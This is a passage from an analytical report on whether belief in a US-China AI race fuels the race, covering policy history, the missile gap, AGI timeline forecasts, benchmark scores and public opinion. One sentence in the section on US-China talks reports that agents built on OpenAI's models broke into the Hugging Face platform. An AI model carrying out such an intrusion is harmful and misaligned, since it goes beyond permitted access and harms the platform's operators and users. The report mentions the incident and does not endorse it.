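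The conditions do not forbid Anthropic from acting alone. Anthropic (2026) says in the policy's change log that version 3.1, from April, made it clearer that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still had a separate appendix for the commitments related to competitors.

A developer's promise to hold back if others do is useful only if somebody can tell whether the others have. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Two companies could each sincerely believe that they were meeting the standard and that the other was not. Anthropic would prefer that third parties judge every frontier developer's case for safety, ideally with government backing. If those judgments were public, each company would learn what its rivals were doing and know that they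 had all heard the same verdict.

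## Can the belief in an AI race bring the race about?

Two companies in the same country could hire the same inspector, but the United States and China have no inspector whom both governments trust. Officials on each side therefore judge the other largely by its plans, spending and speeches. Many American officials and executives see these as signs of a race. The *race belief* is the shared belief that companies or states are competing to develop advanced AI and that the first to succeed will win. This belief may be true, but it may also lead people to do what it predicts, as the rumour about Merton's bank did.

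### How a claim could become a contest

Suppose China's government mainly wants AI for factories and hospitals, but an American senator announces that China is racing to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. American officials and executives believe the senator. Expecting China to rush, they spend more, cut off China's supply of advanced chips, and drop a testing rule that would have delayed American models by three months. Officials in Beijing notice and conclude that the Americans are seeking a decisive advantage. They then start the programme the senator described, which makes the senator seem to have been right all along.

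Anyone who wanted to show that this had really happened would need evidence for every link.

| Link | What would confirm it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone claims that a rival is racing | The claim goes well beyond what the rival was doing at the time | Evidence from the time supports the claim |
| Officials and companies come to expect a race | Surveys or internal papers show their expectations changing after the claim | They already expected a race, or they repeat the claim without believing it |
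| They spend more and drop safety measures | They give the rival as their reason, and act differently when the rival is not an issue | They would have done the same for profit, or out of dislike for regulation |
| The rival takes this as proof and speeds up | The rival's own papers cite these moves, and its programme grows after them | Its programme was growing already, or grew for domestic reasons |

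The last link is the hardest to document because the best evidence would be in Chinese government files. But the earlier links can do harm even without it. If the United States drops a testing rule because it wrongly believes China is racing, American developers will release models with less testing, whatever China does next.

If an AI race is already under way, the belief in it may lead participants to move faster or less carefully, even though it didn't create the race.

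### How the belief spread in the United States

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched more than seven million news articles from 2012 to 2020 for four ways of presenting AI: as a competition, as a source of killer robots, as an economic gold rush, and as the end of work. Competition was the most common, and in 2020 it appeared about as often as the other three combined. Publications for general readers increasingly presented AI this way, while specialist ones such as *Foreign Affairs* became more varied in how they presented it. CSET suggests that a harder tone among foreign policy writers between 2012 and 2015 may have encouraged the wider public to see AI as a contest.

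However, more than 95 percent of the articles used none of the four, and many were plain financial reporting. The count also measures what journalists wrote rather than what people believed, and it ends two years before ChatGPT was released.

*Mainframes*, an earlier CSET study, examined who used the language of competition and why in about 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and *Foreign Affairs*. Writers mostly used it to explain events, though a growing share used it to call for change or to criticise the idea of a race. In the United States, those who used it to call for change came most often from technology companies, the Senate and the Department of Defense. The share of these outlets' AI coverage that used such language peaked in 2015, two years before the Chinese government published the plan that first alarmed many Americans. CSET's count included competition between companies,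 so the early peak does not prove that fear of China came first.

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by the AI news site Transformer, starts with the 2017 plan in which China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned US intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was far outspending the United States on AI. His company won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times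 in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, to support requests ranging from faster data centre construction to looser copyright rules.

Government bodies, as well as companies looking for contracts, spread the belief. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. According to Transformer, administration officials later came to think that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate permanently.

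Transformer shows that people with something to gain made the argument to powerful officials. It does not show that the officials would have thought otherwise without hearing it, and it acknowledges that some of the advocates had honest concerns. Transformer also has ties to both sides. Its main funder supported CSET and RAND, two institutions the article describes as shaping Biden's policy, and the article draws on a paper co-written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a prominent critic of race talk.

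People have also used the belief in a race to argue for opposite policies. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the United States must keep advanced chips from China, and that he told an event in 2025 that selling them was "mortgaging our future." Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The belief alone therefore cannot explain which policy a government will accept, but it does make it harder for anyone in the debate to argue for slowing down.

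### Do arms-race messages change minds?

*Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe's 2019 survey of American attitudes, tested how people respond to different messages about an arms race. The 2,000 American adults surveyed in June 2018 read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles. One said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, and quoted a national security official. Another warned that the race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

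Participants then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

Neither the call to stay ahead nor Hawking's appeal had a detectable effect. Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment, but Zhang and Dafoe describe the reduction as 27 percent in one place and as slight in another, so its size is unclear. Answers to the two statements were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05), which suggests that many people saw no conflict between arming and cooperating.

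The weak effects do not show that the belief in a race is harmless. Everyone in the experiment, including the comparison group, had read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment could not compare them with people who had not. Participants may also have expected a close contest from the start. When Zhang and Dafoe asked separate groups to rate each country's AI research, 46 percent rated America's above average or best in the world, and 52 percent said the same of China's. The survey was conducted more than four years before ChatGPT's release, and a newspaper quotation may matter less to people who have since formed their own opinions.

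### Safety measures that gave way

Opponents of safety measures often mention China, but a measure can fail for other reasons. In 2024 a California bill, SB 1047, would have required companies to test powerful models before release. Transformer reports that a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

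In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. On the same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model whose quality surprised many Americans. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke the order, because it had hampered American companies with no regard for whether China would hamper its own. R1 gave Trump a justification afterwards, but it can hardly have caused the decision, since he had already pledged to undo Biden's AI rules.

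The evidence is better for a decision in May 2026. Hours before the signing ceremony, Trump called off an executive order that would have set up government testing of the most powerful models before their release. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*).

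*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the order was very mild. Companies could choose whether to take part, and the draft stated explicitly that it created no licensing requirement. Sacks had telephoned Trump that morning and reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review could become compulsory, slow American development and hand China the lead. So the person who made the decision gave China as his reason, as the chain requires.

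Another source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation." If so, he might have cancelled the ceremony without thinking of China. The White House released a version of the order on 2 June, less than two weeks later. The belief in a race probably delayed this safety measure and may have weakened it, but did not prevent it.

### The case for taking the race seriously

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned about race talk before most of these events. They treat the story of a race and an actual race as separate dangers, either of which could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. They look for other ways of describing AI development that would encourage collaboration. But they accept that the talk reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small number of researchers and China had announced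 its AI ambitions.

Ó hÉigeartaigh has since made a stronger claim than the one he made with Cave. Transformer quotes him as calling the story of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The story is a fiction only if China is not racing, whereas the earlier warning about the effects of race talk could be right even if China were.

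Chinese companies, however, compete seriously in both chips and models. A 2025 commentary from the University of Technology Sydney describes Huawei's Ascend 910C chip as comparable to the best American products and says that China files over 70 percent of the world's AI patents. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. The Conversation's *China and the US are racing to develop AI weapons*, an older article, describes a range of Chinese military projects under way even though Beijing had not published a strategy for them. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

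A government that told its citizens there was no competition would also be misleading them, and it would lose their trust when the next Chinese model appeared. It might then find it harder to defend any safety measure. OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete with each other even if China had no AI industry. Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, describes two barely controlled races, one between the superpowers and one among a handful of companies.

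China's policy may also change. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would "wake up" to AGI. If he is right, a country that waited for proof might act too late, because chip factories and power stations take years to build. He has since started a fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, so he stands to gain if people believe him. This financial interest is a reason to check his argument carefully, but does not refute it.

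Rivalry can also lead governments to fund safety work. During the Cold War the United States developed permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s it shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union because both sides would suffer from an accidental war (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). An American agency that fears Chinese hackers likewise has reason to pay for secure models. It seems less likely to fund tests that would delay an American release.

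### What China has said and done

Transformer compares the belief in an AI race with published Chinese policy. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and help the country cope with an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence," which is vague by the standards of Chinese planning. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led AGI programme would probably require.

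Investment follows a similar pattern. Zhipu AI has raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. This comparison is selective, because Alibaba is far larger than Zhipu and can pay for models out of its own revenue. But Chan (2026), in *China is running multiple AI races*, argues for a broader difference in approach, with American companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in pursuit of AGI while Chinese companies compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products.

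These documents count against the claim that Beijing was running a state-led sprint to AGI by early 2026, but they are consistent with the milder claim that China wants to be a leader in AI, which its government has said since 2017. Graylin takes roughly this view in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. He accepts that the competition is real but thinks the American story of a decisive finish line is incomplete.

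American policy has made the evidence harder to interpret. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, points out that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese companies, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. They have fewer chips partly because of US export controls. So the lack of a sprint may mean that China does not want one, or only that it does not yet have the means. Somebody who believes in the race can take China's restraint as proof that the controls are working.

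There is less evidence about how Chinese officials interpret American moves. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is the mechanism the chain predicts, but the evidence is a single remark from a conference.

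Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and China's responses as a "snowball effect." Huawei's chips are an example. The United States cut off supplies because it feared a Chinese push for AI, which gave Chinese companies more reason to buy chips made at home. Americans now cite those chips as evidence of how fast China is moving. But China had announced its ambition to lead in AI five years before the 2022 controls, so the controls probably sped up an effort that had already begun.

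### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

Historians know much more about the missile gap, because governments have since declassified many of the files. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and Khrushchev then boasted about mass production. The United States could not observe most of Soviet territory, and its intelligence estimates of the late 1950s allowed for as many as 500 Soviet missiles by the early 1960s. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the charge that the United States had fallen behind.

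The missile gap was in America's favour, by about ten to one in 1961. President Eisenhower had reason to doubt the more alarming estimates, because U-2 spy planes had found no sign of a large Soviet force, though they had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. He wanted to keep the flights secret, so the best evidence against a Soviet lead stayed private while newspapers carried the claim on their front pages. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no gap. By September, satellite photographs had led the intelligence agencies to cut their estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers.

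The United States kept building missiles anyway. In March 1961, weeks after McNamara's remark, Kennedy asked Congress to fund more missile submarines and greater capacity to produce the new Minuteman missile. The country eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. McNamara reportedly chose that number because he expected Congress to reject a lower one. He no longer believed in the gap, but he thought others wanted the missiles it had seemed to justify.

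The Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to offset the American lead. By the end of the decade it had built enough intercontinental missiles to roughly match the United States, so the false claim of a missile gap had helped to produce two large arsenals.

It was not the only cause. The Soviet Union was hostile, and it really had tested its missile first. Kennedy had promised a stronger defence, and the air force wanted far more missiles than it got. Soviet leaders may have been responding to their humiliation in Cuba as much as to the Minutemen. The case supports the first three links well, but the last only in part.

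The missile gap also differs from the AI race in who made the claim. Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet strength and wanted Americans to believe him, whereas Americans have made most of the claims about a Chinese sprint to AGI, and Chinese plans are more modest. False claims about AI may also be harder to correct. Satellite images can show how many missile launchers a country has, but an image of a data centre does not show what its owners are training there.

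### Talking without putting on the brakes

The belief in an AI race has not stopped the US and Chinese governments from talking. In 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin a dialogue on AI. When they met in Washington in September, they added a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. By then, agents built on OpenAI's models had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

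Trump did not treat the dialogue as a reason to slow down, and the day after the September summit ended he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). To a Chinese official wondering whether American companies would ever show restraint, this was a clear public signal not to expect it from the president.

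The US and China continued to mix cooperation with rivalry in November. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said both sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Six days later the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

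BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed on basic safeguards, but the official accounts did not quite match. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said both leaders had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions." The Chinese state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, and it did not mention weapons. For the agreement to become common knowledge, both governments would need to announce the same commitment in the same terms, so that each knew what the other thought it had promised.

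Even a modest channel for reporting incidents needs that kind of precision. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. If they managed this and Beijing warned Washington about a runaway agent, Washington would learn about the danger and also see that China was willing to admit a failure to its main rival. Bucknall and colleagues think that shared protocols and ways of verifying what AI developers are doing may be especially suitable for cooperation between rivals. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

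## How do expectations of AI's power and arrival date affect support for restraint?

When two governments agree to test AI models before release, both lose time, and each will consider the delay worthwhile only if it expects the models to be dangerous. Expectations about the technology therefore matter as much as expectations about rivals. Alder's view of Birch determines how likely it thinks Birch is to wait, while its view of AI determines what it expects to gain or lose from each outcome. Its view of AI has to rest partly on promises, because the systems in question do not exist yet.

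### How a promise becomes an obligation

Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, examined how promises about a technology shape the work that follows. He studied a research project at the chemical company AKZO, the rise of membranes for filtering liquids and gases, and the worldwide race for high-definition television, and concluded that promises turn into requirements. Researchers in the *sociology of expectations* took up this idea. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, write that expectations "guide activities, provide structure and legitimation, attract interest and foster investment." Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, think expectations matter most before a product reaches the market, when nobody can yet show that it is useful but it still needs funding.

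Promises about a technology first attract money and allies. Microsoft invested billions in OpenAI, which aimed to build AGI but had none to sell. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of essays by AGI developers, draws on Borup and colleagues to note that promises also bring talent and legitimacy, and that these make the promises more likely to come true.

Once enough others are working on a technology, staying out looks negligent. Engineers in the membrane industry kept asking what Shell and Japan were planning, and took the efforts of others as proof that they had to take part. One of them told van Lente that if a university was now writing the history of membranes, membranes must be worth taking into account. AI had reached a similar point by 2019. The Pentagon's strategy that year presented adopting AI as a duty as well as an opportunity, warning that failure to do so would leave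 "legacy systems irrelevant to the defense of our people."

A president who has promised that his country will lead in AI also risks looking as if he has broken his word if he accepts a delay. At a White House summit in 2018, the first Trump administration promised to keep the United States the global leader in AI. In May 2026, Trump called off the order on testing and gave America's lead as his reason, though he may well have done the same without the earlier promise.

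Most of this research consists of case studies of technologies that attracted attention, so it cannot show how often a promised technology fails. But it gives reason to be wary of treating excitement as evidence. *Biomass boom or bubble* (2016) reconstructed two cycles of hype and disappointment in biomass gasification, a way of getting energy from plant matter. Expectations followed changes in the surrounding context more than they followed technical progress.

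### If AI is overhyped

*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defines AI hype as claims about performance or capability that have neither empirical support nor a rigorous theoretical basis. Under this definition, a claim that was hype when someone made it can later turn out to be true.

Sceptics include some AI researchers and many people who have seen a chatbot make a basic mistake. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, takes a moderate sceptical position. They expect AI to spread slowly through the economy. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a blog post by dkalish, describes a debate in which Kapoor argued that AI excels at some work and is very limited at other work. His opponent, Eli Lifland, expected AGI much sooner than Kapoor did, though both debaters thought it would not come overnight.

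Scepticism about AI weakens support for restraint only if it reduces the perceived danger more than the perceived prize for getting there first. A three-month delay sets a company back just as much whether or not the danger is real, so a company that thinks the danger is imaginary won't delay to avoid it. But a sceptical company also expects to gain less by rushing. Suppose Alder had believed that the first company to reach AGI would shut out its rivals for good, which made rushing alone worth 5. If Alder stops believing this, rushing alone might be worth only 3, which would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

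People who complain about AI hype may also want more oversight, because a hospital that believes the advertising and buys an unreliable system can hurt patients this year. They would probably support reliability testing but be less interested in pausing training.

Researchers do not seem to have tested whether support for a safety measure changes when people come to think AI is overhyped. The nearest evidence is a survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Experts who wanted to build more powerful systems as fast as possible held quite different technical beliefs from those who wanted never to build AGI. Their beliefs may have produced their preferences, or they may have picked beliefs to suit what they already wanted. The researchers also gave participants short readings, which barely changed their views.

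### If powerful AI is near

The heads of several AI companies expect very capable systems within a few years, and the American public has expected them soon since at least 2018. According to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, Americans surveyed that year saw an even chance of such a system by 2026, while experts surveyed at about the same time said 2061. In a 2023 survey of Americans, the median estimate was two years for AGI and five for superintelligence, excluding respondents who said never (*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024)). The survey did not define either term, so some respondents may have been thinking of something like a better ChatGPT.

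The Sentience Institute, which ran the 2023 survey, argues that if people expect such systems within five years, policymakers should expect more support for AI laws. This is plausible, but the institute did not measure it. Companies have more reason to rush if they think the next model will decide who wins. Citizens could therefore ask for rules while companies race to finish before the rules arrive.

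Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether forecasts of AI's arrival change the public's worries about automation and views on policy. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers from software engineers to nurses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group received no timeline. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own and other people's jobs, said how worried they were, and rated policies such as limits on automation, retraining and a universal basic income.

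A nearer date did not generally increase worry or support for any of the policies, according to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). With the three dates combined, the readings raised concern about unemployment but did not change what people wanted the government to do. Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss by itself. The researchers' tentative explanation is that people found the distant date more credible, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

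This is good evidence against the idea that announcing an early date will produce demands for action. It is weaker evidence about AI safety, since the policies concerned jobs and respondents weren't asked about a pause in training or outside inspection. Reading one short text may also affect people differently than months of news would.

Making the danger sound greater may not work much better. In a test of messages on 1,063 people, reported in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), warnings about human extinction had the least potential to mobilise them, and warnings about jobs and children had the most. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on executives or ministers, so the claim that expecting powerful AI soon makes them race rests on theory and their public statements.

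### If it is far away

People who expect AGI in 2050 have a reason to delay regulation, because rules written now may not suit the technology that arrives and governments will know more later. The counterargument is that institutions take a long time to build. If governments need ten years to train inspectors, agree on tests and learn to trust one another's results, they would have to start within ten years to be ready for a danger twenty years away.

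Vague promises can also encourage waiting. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games* examines two uses of nanotechnology, organic electronics and drug delivery. Broad promises influenced policy debates, but companies played a "waiting game," reluctant to invest in anything concrete because nobody had specified what customers would eventually want. The study was about investment, but something similar could happen with safety. Everyone might agree that advanced AI will one day need strict oversight, while no company or government pays for it because each is waiting for another to define what the oversight should involve.

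One advantage of a distant arrival date for coordination is that nobody yet knows who will be ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, teams are safest when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A company may likewise find it easier to accept a strict testing rule before it knows whether the rule will help it keep a lead or cause it to lose one.

In Menon and Zhang's experiment, the group that read about 2060 was more worried than the group given no date, and supported the policies about as much. The experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that a distant arrival date makes people complacent.

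### If nothing can stop it

Governments have told their citizens for years that AI is coming whatever anyone does. In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) compared official AI strategies from China, the United States, France and Germany and found much the same story in all four. The governments present AI as a break with history or as the successor to earlier industrial revolutions. They then say that international competition makes it necessary, as Germany did when it warned in its high-tech strategy that "the fast beat the slow." Finally, leaders describe an uncertain future and offer to guide the country through it.

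Bareis and Katzenbach point out a tension in national AI strategies, which present the building of AI as beyond anyone's control but treat who wins and who benefits as matters of national will. If AI sweeps over societies regardless of what people choose, leaders have little to decide. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that talk of AGI presents it as both inevitable and imminent, and that this combination favours investment and light regulation.

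If somebody will build the system anyway, the argument goes, restraint is futile because a company that holds back changes only who builds it, so it may as well compete. In Alder's table, this sets the chance that Birch will wait at zero, which makes restraint worth 0 to Alder and rushing worth 2. The claim that the system is inevitable is therefore a prediction about other people, though it sounds like one about technology, and it can make itself true like the rumour about the bank.

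The argument also conflates the claim that somebody will eventually build very powerful AI, which may well be true, with the claim that a particular company must release a particular model in March without testing it. The second claim does not follow from the first. A person can accept the first and still think that three more months of testing would prevent a disaster.

Many critics believe people are less willing to regulate AI when its development feels inevitable. An essay on Transforming Society raises the possibility that the European Union will discard its own rules to keep up in the AI race. FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises against saying that AI "thinks" or "decides," on the grounds that people who see AI as humanlike are more likely to accept harm as inevitable and assume that nobody can intervene. Neither source measured this effect.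 An American poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, suggests otherwise. Most respondents expected advanced AI to be built, but nearly three-quarters still wanted slow, heavily regulated development.

That poll counts against the strongest version of the claim, but it measured opinions, which take little effort to give. A voter who thinks regulation is hopeless can still tell a pollster that she wants it. Her pessimism would matter more if someone asked her to write to a legislator or change her vote.

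### Two tests that gave more than one answer

All four expectations would be easier to judge if people agreed on what current systems can do. Two tests in 2026 show that such agreement is hard to reach, even when the testers are careful and publish everything.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments that a player has to work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. On 3 September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation had used two different *harnesses*, the software that presents the task to a model, keeps track of what has happened and passes on the model's moves. The lower score came from a standard harness that treats every company's models alike. The higher one came from a harness with features that OpenAI had designed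 to manage what the model keeps in view.

Both numbers are correct. The 62.7 percent figure is the fair one for comparing Astra with another company's model. But 99.9 percent may be a better guide to how dangerous Astra could be, because anyone determined to misuse a model would give it the most helpful software they could find. A non-expert could also reasonably conclude that progress has been fast, since the best score in March was half a percent. Neither figure shows that Astra is AGI, and the foundation says it is not claiming that.

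The other test measures how long a task a model can handle. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In June it gave three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. METR said the figures were not robust, and it had warned in May that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks.

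METR estimated in January that horizons had been doubling every 89 days since 2024. The lowest figure, 11 hours, and the highest, 270 hours, are about 4.6 doublings apart, or more than a year of progress at that rate. Two people who both trust METR could therefore disagree by a year about when to expect a future system.

A non-expert could reasonably conclude from this that GPT-5.6 Sol can probably do some software tasks that would take an expert a full working day. Whether it can do a month's work is unknown, and it would be a mistake to quote 270 hours as a finding or to infer from the spread that the model is weak.

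Figures this far apart are a problem for any agreement that depends on a threshold. If Alder and Birch had promised extra testing for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, one company could cite the 11-hour figure and release at once, while the other cited 71 hours and accused it of cheating. The companies would have done better to agree beforehand on the harness, the tasks and how to handle a result outside the range the tasks can measure.

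### Forecasts that everyone has read

A well-known forecast is a public signal. A minister who reads it learns something about AI and also learns that other ministers have probably read it.

The most prominent example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three colleagues published in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI systems might take over AI research during 2027. It has two endings, one in which a race leads to human extinction and one in which the leading company slows down. At publication, the team considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median estimates were later. Many readers know the title but not this caveat. The team has continued to revise its estimates, and in April 2026 it judged that METR's time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months.

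The website Metaculus collects predictions from volunteers. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts, members of the public and "superforecasters," who have done unusually well in past forecasting contests. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives results from April and May 2026. The Metaculus figures are from late July.

| What arrives | Who is forecasting | Median date |
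|---|---|---|
| 80 percent success on software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more | Superforecasters | 2028 |
| | Experts | 2030 |
| | Public | 2037 |
| "Weakly general" AI | Metaculus | August 2028 |
| The first general AI system | Metaculus | October 2032 |
| AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Superforecasters | 2047 |
| | Experts | 2050 |

The gap between 2032 and 2050 comes partly from how AGI is defined. The institute's definition is very demanding, requiring AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The same experts expect AI to manage a full day of software work by 2030, which matters to anyone who cites 2050 as a reason to wait.

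The dates in such forecasts can also move later. In December 2023, according to the Sentience Institute, Metaculus forecast weakly general AI for March 2026 and general AI for August 2032. By July 2026, the first date had moved more than two years later, almost as much time as had passed, while the second had hardly changed. The Sentience Institute cautions that the forecasts depend heavily on how Metaculus defines each milestone.

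A single famous date for AI's arrival is likely to get more weight than its accuracy deserves, as public information does in Morris and Shin's model. Publishing the whole range of forecasts would make it harder for everyone to settle on the same year just because everyone else had heard of it.

### Do short forecasts speed AI up?

Critics think predictions that AGI will arrive soon serve as advertisements. An investor who expects AGI in 2028 has reason to invest now, and that money helps AGI arrive sooner. Warnings can have the same effect, because a technology powerful enough to destroy humanity also sounds valuable. Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned for years that AGI could kill everyone, but Sam Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate it. Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical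 in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing an opponent, but he had first-hand knowledge of the decisions he described.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues said they hoped *AI 2027* would start a wide conversation about where AI is heading and how to steer it. If they are right about the dates, keeping quiet about them would leave governments unprepared, while companies that track their own progress closely would keep racing anyway. A forecaster who misstates a date to make people behave better loses the trust that made the forecast useful.

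Nobody has measured whether forecasts that AI will arrive soon do more to increase investment or support for restraint. A single fund manager who believes such a forecast can invest immediately, whereas restraint requires several companies or governments to believe it, draw the same lesson from it and expect the others to do so too. Even if everyone took the forecast equally seriously, it could therefore raise investment long before it produced an agreement. Menon and Zhang's results make this more worrying, because public pressure might have sped up an agreement, but the public seems largely unmoved by early dates.

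A forecast is more likely to help if it comes with specific actions to take. An investor can use "AGI by 2028" alone, but a minister also needs to know which tests to require and who else has agreed to require them.

### What a failed warning costs

Some of these dates will pass without the predicted advances. Americans put an even chance on human-level machines by 2026, and that year has already arrived. Research on natural disasters gives some idea of how people respond to warnings after earlier predictions fail, though the evidence is mixed.

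Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm ratio was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, found little sign of such an effect on the South Carolina coast, where people had faced calls to evacuate in 1996 for two hurricanes that came ashore in North Carolina. One reason may be that people have days to follow the news and decide for themselves whether to flee a hurricane, but only minutes to respond to a tornado, so they have to rely on the siren.

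On that reasoning, AI is closer to the hurricane, because people have years to look at other evidence. But an AI warning may never prove clearly right or wrong, unlike a tornado warning, which does so within the hour. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, saying people might misuse it, and released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Some people saw this as a false alarm, while others saw a sensible trial of caution that delayed the release by a few months. A warning that works also looks like a mistake afterwards, as happened when programmers fixed date errors in the world's computers before the year 2000 and little went wrong.

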